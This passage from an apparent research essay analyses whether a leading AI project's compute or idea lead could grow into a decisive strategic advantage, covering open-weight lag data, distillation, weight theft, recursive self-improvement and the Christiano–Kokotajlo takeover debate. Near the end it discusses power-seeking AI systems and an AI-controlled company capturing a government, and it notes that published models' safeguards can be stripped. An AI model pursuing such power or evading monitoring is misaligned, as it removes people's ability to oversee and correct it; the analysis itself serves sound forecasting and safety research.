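If the better model usually wins but chance plays a part of fixed size, a shrinking gap between the models eventually becomes small relative to chance, and the contest approaches an even bet. In games decided by relative strength, the leader's advantage can grow instead. Suppose, for illustration, that strength were proportional to compute, and that two programs started equal but the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's grew 3.57-fold each year. The leader would win 78% of head-to-head games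 after one year, 93% after two and 98% after three, although both programs would by then be equally good at beating a human amateur. Gundlach and colleagues recognise that their conclusion may fail against an opponent who looks for situations that the weaker system handles badly. They add that the leader's advantage may shrink again as both sides approach perfect play, which is possible in a board game but hard to define in a war or a market.

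### Efficiency helps leaders as well as followers

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. People often cite falling costs like these as a reason to expect leads to disappear. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the money it already spends. The largest spender starts from the highest level, so it gets new capabilities first.

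As chips and algorithms improve, an ability that appears at a certain level of performance comes within reach of the largest investors first, then ordinary companies, and finally research groups and individuals. By then, the largest investors have moved on to more advanced abilities. An ability can therefore spread to everyone without changing the developers' ranking.

The simplest version of this argument assumes that spending stays constant and everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time. Pilz and colleagues note that both assumptions probably understate the leader's advantage, because large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves. The value of a lead also depends on how performance translates into usefulness. If a new ability appears suddenly, the leader may briefly monopolise it. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did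 in recognising handwritten digits, followers catch up. In share trading or litigation, a small margin over the opponent can be very valuable.

Even if model capability reaches a ceiling, the leader still has more chips, so it can run more copies of its model, or faster ones, than a follower with an equally good model. It may also have used its early start to lock in customers. These advantages come from compute, but they would not show up in a comparison of the models.

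This argument is also a problem for anyone relying on a careful leader. If the leader finds that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, others will still be able to build one as costs fall. The leader's restraint gives everyone else some time to prepare. How much time depends on the lag between leaders and followers, which researchers have measured.

### How far behind the followers are

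The best-studied followers are the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many are Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on its capabilities index from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older leader. The best open-weight model averaged 8 points behind the current leader, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch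 AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

A follower with a fixed budget should fall about seven points further behind each year on an index like this, but the distance has stayed nearly constant. The open-weight developers are evidently keeping pace in effective compute, whether by spending more, finding better methods or copying. They are more like the two projects with a constant ratio of compute than like the follower in the convergence model, so their steady lag neither confirms nor refutes that model.

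The capability lead is also shorter than compute alone would suggest. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a tenfold compute disadvantage should put a follower about ten and a half months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training FLOP. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 six months earlier with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference in efficiency.

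Epoch AI gives two reasons why the lag may be longer than the index suggests. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. Second, the leading companies sometimes don't release their best models, so those models never enter the index.

Tests of cyberattack skills give broadly similar lags. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.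 For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

That narrowing may not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on its cyber index, where the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

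A follower can be four months behind the leader and still trail by a wide margin. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at that moment scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a leader reached the follower's current score. If the leader has just made a large jump, the lag will hardly have changed, but the gap in scores may have doubled.

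Some advances also take longer to copy than others. Ihle (2025), in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, a capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, although it did not fully catch up. GPT-4's advantage came largely from the scale of its training, while o1's came from a new method. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with a compute lead lasting longer than a lead based on a method others can copy.

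Benchmarks may miss the difference that matters to users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it received. But they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### Who holds first place

One top company's lead over another is much shorter. According to the scores in Epoch AI's table, first place on the capabilities index passed from one company to another about six times between July 2025 and March 2026.

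| Release | Model | Company | Score | Margin over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 0.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |

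Gemini 3 Pro was first for 23 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14. The uncertainty ranges overlap in every case, so some of these changes may not be real, and the companies may have been level for much of the period. Release dates also add to the turnover, because a company that is about to release a better model is behind on the index until it does.

The membership of the leading group has been far more stable. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. So a large advantage in compute has kept a group of companies ahead for years, but it has not kept any one of them in first place for long. This is a serious problem for premise 3, which concerns a single project. If a careful company leads its nearest American competitor by a few weeks, it gains little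 time from both being months ahead of China.

### Secrecy, distillation and theft

In the convergence model, followers share fully in algorithmic progress. If the leader instead kept half of it secret, the follower would gain only 1.67-fold a year from algorithms (the square root of 2.8), while the leader would still gain 2.8-fold. The gap in loss after ten years would then be 0.21 instead of 0.09. If none of the leader's progress reached the follower, the gap would be 0.49. Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures would still converge eventually, as long as some progress reaches everyone, but with so much secrecy that could happen only after any race had ended.

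Distillation makes a compute lead less likely to last, because it lets a follower copy the leader's abilities cheaply. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a good model to a nearly leading one, and that every advance at the frontier gives Chinese laboratories a better model to distill from. It credits part of their progress to their researchers, compute and training methods.

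In distillation, a student model can learn only from the outputs its teacher model provides. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did poorly on advanced cyberattacks. One plausible mechanism is that leading American models refuse many requests for help with such attacks, so their answers contain little of that skill to copy. A leader could protect more of its advantage by not releasing its best model, but it would lose the revenue, and outsiders would then underestimate its lead.

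In the convergence model, a follower that stole the leader's weights after five years would immediately cut the gap from 0.18 to zero. A year later, the leader's new model would be 0.04 ahead, compared with 0.17 without the theft. The follower would need more than four further years to train anything better than the stolen model on its own budget. A leader that published its weights would give everyone the same benefit and could not undo the decision. AISI notes that users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

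Stealing or publishing a model does not transfer the leader's chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model at the same speed, and would have a tenth as much compute to develop the next one.

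## Whether AI research by AI turns a small lead into a large one

A project's lead might grow even if its rivals match its spending, because its AI can help build the next AI. Better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, and they call its extreme form an intelligence explosion.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, says he thinks that perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become two to twenty times faster, while Davidson's own estimates include a thousandfold gain in capabilities within a year. Each copy needs chips, so compute limits how many a project can run.

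### A four-month lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, which is about the average lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026. Capability here means a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research a system does in a day. If it doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

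Suppose growth keeps speeding up, so that capability is proportional to 1 / (time left before a limit date). A leader with x months left is then (x + 4) / x times as capable as a follower with x + 4 months left.

| Leader's time left | Ratio under steady doubling | Ratio under accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 1.11 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 5 |
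| 1 week | 2 | 18 |

The lead in months stays the same in both cases. The leader's advantage is smaller under accelerating growth than under steady doubling until the last four months, when it becomes larger. Someone who measured only the lag between the two projects would have no warning of this change.

At the limit date the formula gives infinite capability, which no finite stock of chips could produce. Real growth has to fall below the curve before then, when chips, electricity or the time that experiments take begin to limit it. Suppose this happens to the leader one month before its limit date, when it is five times as capable as the follower, and its capability then doubles only every four months. The follower is still on the steep part of the curve, and after four months the ratio is back to two. If the leader stops improving altogether, the follower catches up in those four months.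 The large ratio lasts only a few months, so its importance depends on what a leader could do in that time, which premise 4 covers.

### The condition for acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when growth would speed up by itself. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much training compute. Let E be the percentage by which the yearly improvement in A rises when A rises by 1%, with the numbers of human researchers and chips held fixed.

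If E is 1, A's growth rate is constant, so A doubles at regular intervals. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The accelerating curve in the table corresponds to E = 2. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls, and a fixed lead in months matters less over time. With E = 0.5, for example, A grows as the square of time, so a project with a four-month lead has 2.25 times its rival's A one year after it begins research, but only 1.19 times after four years.

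E has two parts. One is the direct effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors this is well below 1, because people find the easier ideas first. The other part is the AI loop, in which greater efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. The loop has to make up the difference. For measurement, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as

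return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If efficiency has the same effect, the condition holds when each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

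Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive, which implies a gain per point of ln 4 / 16, or about 0.087. AI would have had to make them about twelve times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

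A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9% per point, the loop has a little over half the strength it would need to reach the threshold. In this model, a lasting 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise efficiency by about 2.3%, compared with 1% without the loop.

The result depends heavily on the return to research. Epoch AI's best guess for total algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the loop would already pass. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly for showing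 which quantities to measure.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Their formula gives his result if AI actually made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so much of the disagreement could depend on how much one trusts what engineers at Anthropic report.

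Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a process has two stages that take equal work, and AI keeps reducing the work in only one of them. The total can fall by at most half. Some components also have a ceiling. For example, chips already running at 50% of their peak speed can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. The leader would enter each spurt first and extend its lead for a while, then lose part of that lead as the follower went through the same spurt.

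An experiment by METR suggests how soon the easy gains might run out. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much less steeply, with labour costing roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' results come from a single run on a task that people had already worked on extensively, so they may be weak evidence about research that opens a new direction.

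### Whether extra researchers can replace extra chips

The analysis so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but research takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments run on chips. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If AI suddenly gave a company a thousand times as many researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. The table below shows research output, as a multiple of its starting level, for a project in which researchers and compute at first contribute equally.

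| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers and 10 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (either replaces the other fully) | 5.5 | 500 | 505 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of compute and labour. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so a lack of chips would not necessarily stop the loop. When they allowed for the growing demands of experiments near the frontier, they got the opposite result, with σ near zero.

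A useful experiment may have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run. If so, a company whose chip stock and largest run have both grown tenfold can do no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on research compute and wages. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which both of them also worked on, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

Davidson's thousandfold gain requires AI researchers to get far more out of the chips a company already has. They might do so by choosing better experiments, catching errors before a run starts, and learning more from small models. The usual objection is that ideas which work in small models often fail in large ones, and that past improvements in methods have favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies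 expected to have more compute every year and wanted methods that would use it. A company with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

Epoch AI's writers have treated the question as open. Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in a 2025 Epoch AI article that the debate needs experiments. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on working in parallel could delay an intelligence explosion even after AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for part of this problem by assuming that researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. But it leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so its results apply only if those bottlenecks do not limit progress.

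A direct test would randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A disruption at OpenAI in August 2026 is weak evidence that compute was scarcer than ideas there. When new security rules restricted work on its model Astra, the compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other uses for the chips ready. But this was one week at one company, and it does not show how valuable the replacement work was.

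### A lead in compute and a lead in ideas

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI research by AI cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The speed of research then depends mainly on compute, and a project with twice the chips can run about twice as many experiments. A project ahead only in ideas can use them to train a better model, but that model does little to speed up the search for the next idea. Its lead lasts until rivals rediscover or copy what it knows.

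If AI researchers can replace experiments, a lead in ideas reinforces itself, because a better model is a better researcher. Cunningham and colleagues derive from a 2023 study that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index helps research about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lead is nearly five points, which by this conversion adds as much research labour as having two to four times the chips. A project four months ahead in ideas could perhaps keep up with a rival that had three times its compute, but probably not with one that had ten times. The 2023 study used much older models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

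More chips are an advantage even in this case because they run more AI researchers. Suppose two projects start level on the accelerating curve, research speed is proportional to compute, and the follower has half the leader's chips. If the leader starts 24 months before its limit date, then with one month left it is 12.5 times as capable as the follower and 11.5 months ahead. A difference in compute can thus increase a lead in months, whereas a project that started four months ahead with equal compute would stay four months ahead.

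A lead in ideas can also become a lead in compute, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening at individual companies already. This process is slower than improving software, because someone has to build the chips and data centres, but it does not require AI to do any research.

### Amodei's argument for a durable lead

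In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei uses the scaling laws to argue that a lead in AI might last, and explains why DeepSeek's low training costs do not undermine that argument. He says every leading company regularly finds ways to make training more efficient, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. He guesses that these gains together cut training costs about fourfold a year.

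He thinks companies put this money into training a smarter model, because that is worth more to them than a cheaper one. Their total spending stays the same or rises. American companies would therefore benefit from DeepSeek's efficient methods too, once they applied them to training runs costing billions of dollars.

Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that export controls might keep China from getting the millions of chips needed to build it. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth. He mentioned the feedback loop only as the reason the resulting American lead might last, and did not estimate its strength.

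Export controls are most effective if research depends on large experiments, because better ideas cannot then make up for missing chips. But in that case the feedback loop from AI doing AI research is weak, and the lead lasts only as long as the controls do. If AI systems doing research can replace experiments, the loop may be strong enough to extend a lead, but a country with fewer chips and good models also has a better chance of finding efficient methods. It would still run fewer of these systems, so the controls would slow it down without necessarily shutting it out.

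Amodei explained DeepSeek's R1 partly by the novelty of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which meant that small sums still bought large gains. He expected several companies to be able to make good reasoning models only briefly, until everyone spent more. But open-weight models were still only about four months behind in early 2026, so the followers have kept up far better on general capability than he expected.

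### What the companies have measured

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from the companies that would benefit from it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

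By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge work by AI is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

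The 26% share also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If that work had taken people no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The remaining human steps limit the whole process, and The Decoder reports that code review by people has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The company's other figures vary widely with the measure used. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and those it surveyed thought Claude made them four times as productive. But its risk report of August 2026 did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

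OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, though this figure doesn't measure how much useful work they produced. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

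OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown too. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it does badly become the bottleneck, and compute may also become a tighter constraint.

All these figures are self-reported. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned in January 2026 that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

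METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) was the first detailed outside check. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that part of its lead consists of ideas rivals could use.

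According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This counts against Naam's argument that progress had shown no sign of speeding up, although METR relied on Anthropic's private capability index. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. If that is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast, which would still be consistent with the August finding.

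The report led many people to shorten their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that others now treat that date as the default. One reason to expect a sudden change is that AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in mathematics in about three years. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research similarly rewards persistence and offers plenty of easy discoveries. But testing an idea about large models may take many chips, whereas a computer can check a proof without training a large model.

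None of these measurements compares one company's acceleration with another's, as premise 3 requires. Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid automation but measure it differently, so their figures cannot show whose research is speeding up more. If AI made everyone's research 1.7 times as fast, progress that used to take a follower four months would take about 2.4 months.

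## How large a lead would be decisive

Premise 4 is that a project with a wide enough lead can prevail over all others or hold them back. In early 2026 the best closed models were about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Whether a four-month lead is trivial or overwhelming depends on how much changes in that time and what rivals can do about it.

### Lag and takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its better technology, together with any other strengths, would let it dominate the whole world. A project might have this advantage without using it. If it did use it, it could form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

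Bostrom's argument compares the lag between the leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A rival one year behind is never far behind if the takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts weeks, the leader may finish before the rival begins. Bostrom thought the leader could win even if the second project began its takeoff before the first had finished, because progress might accelerate so sharply that a project just behind the leader would still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. On the accelerating curve described earlier, a four-month lead likewise becomes overwhelming only in the last few weeks.

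*The polarity problem* makes the same comparison for AI systems that seek power for themselves. If the first such system gains power quickly relative to the lag before the second appears, it can stop the second from establishing itself.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference to a system. Getting many details right mattered far more. If progress consists of many small improvements, one project is unlikely to make most of them. The transformer is a partial counterexample, since it made large training runs far more efficient. But every leading project could adopt it, so it gave none of them a lasting lead.

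In a guest section of KatjaGrace's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group will usually sell or license the technology, because an invention is worth more when more people use it. In wartime it may prefer to keep the technology from its enemies, but then countries form coalitions and share what they have, until at most a handful of factions remain. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even that would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

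Budgets have grown since 2014. OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, so by the same arithmetic it would need roughly a 1,100-fold gain. One of Davidson's estimates is that AI doing AI research could increase capabilities a thousandfold within a year. That would come close if it translated fully into economic output, which is a large assumption.

One participant objected that a project doesn't need to match the world economy if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and he thought a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He allowed, however, that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with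 90% if a resource it held suddenly became far more valuable. Compute could be such a resource if AI came to do most of the world's research, but the change would have to be fast and unexpected, or others would buy chips too.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a slower economic route, which it calls a decisive economic advantage. A leader deploys its AI, reinvests the proceeds and pulls further ahead until its lead is essentially permanent. This could make a country or company very rich without giving it the means to disarm anyone.

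### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted this forecast and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a fight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. No country conquered the world this way because several stayed close to the technological frontier and held one another in check. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is equivalent to a 30-year lead, and leads of that length are fairly common in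 technology.

A critic replied that if Germany's 1939 army had appeared in 1910, it would soon have run out of fuel and steel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply enough. Kokotajlo thought it could have conquered western Europe first. Either way, advanced weapons depend on an economy able to support them, which a project ahead only in AI might not have.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without out-researching the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. A hoarder can use its own secrets plus everything others have published, so it can have access to more ideas than anyone else even though it makes a small share of the discoveries. Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled it out. But a whole economy leaks more than one company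 does, and Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research much more than it would speed up spying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff. He likened this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

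### Would the project with the most compute pull ahead?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected that companies sell access to their inventions because the revenue funds more research, so a project that hoarded its inventions would fall behind in compute and eventually in ideas. Kokotajlo answered that rich parent companies could cover the losses for several years, as Google's parent did for DeepMind. He then asked whether, if progress depended mainly on compute, the project with the most compute wouldn't pull ahead for as long as its money lasted.

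Christiano took Kokotajlo to mean a project with more compute than all the others combined. He said such a project would already account for a large share of world spending and would look more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo had meant only a project with more compute than any other single project. He believed DeepMind had the largest budget at the time, yet it had a tiny fraction of the world's compute.

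Christiano replied to this version that if size mattered so much, it would be a gigantic market failure for compute to remain scattered among many small projects, because investors could profit by combining it. He thought such a failure was possible but wanted to know why it would happen. Obvious possible reasons include competition law, national borders and founders who don't want to work for one another, though none of these came up in the exchange. If the compute does end up in one project, that project will be very large and conspicuous long before it can dominate anyone.

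Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. Kokotajlo conceded that in a very fast-growing economy, the investors able to fund a secretive project one year might be relatively poor the next. A government could avoid this by taxing the growth. Another participant suggested that a company could sell its AI's services without revealing how the AI works. Leading AI companies now do this, although rivals can learn a good deal from the outputs through distillation.

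### The flaw he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explained what he called his big mistake, which none of the critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This represents the case in which every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public discoveries, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

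Putting numbers on the analogy shows how much this changes his range. Let everyone's progress become k times as fast, and let s be the share of the extra speed that comes from a project's own hidden research. That research then runs at 1 + s(k − 1) times the old pace. The follower repeats it some years later, while the public discoveries help both projects equally. For the leader to end up as far ahead as 30 years used to put it, its starting lead must be

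30 / (1 + s(k − 1)) years.

| Share from a project's own hidden research | Progress 10 times as fast | Progress 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 4 months |
| 30% | 8 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 16 years | 2.8 years |

The first row is Kokotajlo's original range. The four-month lead over open-weight models would just about qualify in the most extreme case, with total secrecy and progress a hundred times as fast. The leading American companies are often only weeks ahead of one another, and leads that short would not qualify anywhere in the table. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. That rate corresponds to the middle column, and they think much faster progress is possible.

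Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that gradual progress spread over many projects makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought that the required lead shrinks as technological progress speeds up, and that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The table's results are less favorable to such a company unless it starts at least a year ahead, but they leave out several advantages he listed for a leader, such as attracting talent and investment and lobbying for rules that hinder competitors.

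Kokotajlo also remained puzzled, because history seemed to contain more sudden takeovers than his corrected model allowed. In Mexico and Peru, a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires of millions. Participants in the 2014 discussion pointed out that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too. He imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, capturing the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. He came to think it was more useful to ask when people would lose the ability to prevent such a takeover, which might be long before anyone could conquer the world.

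### The Gulf War and the nuclear test

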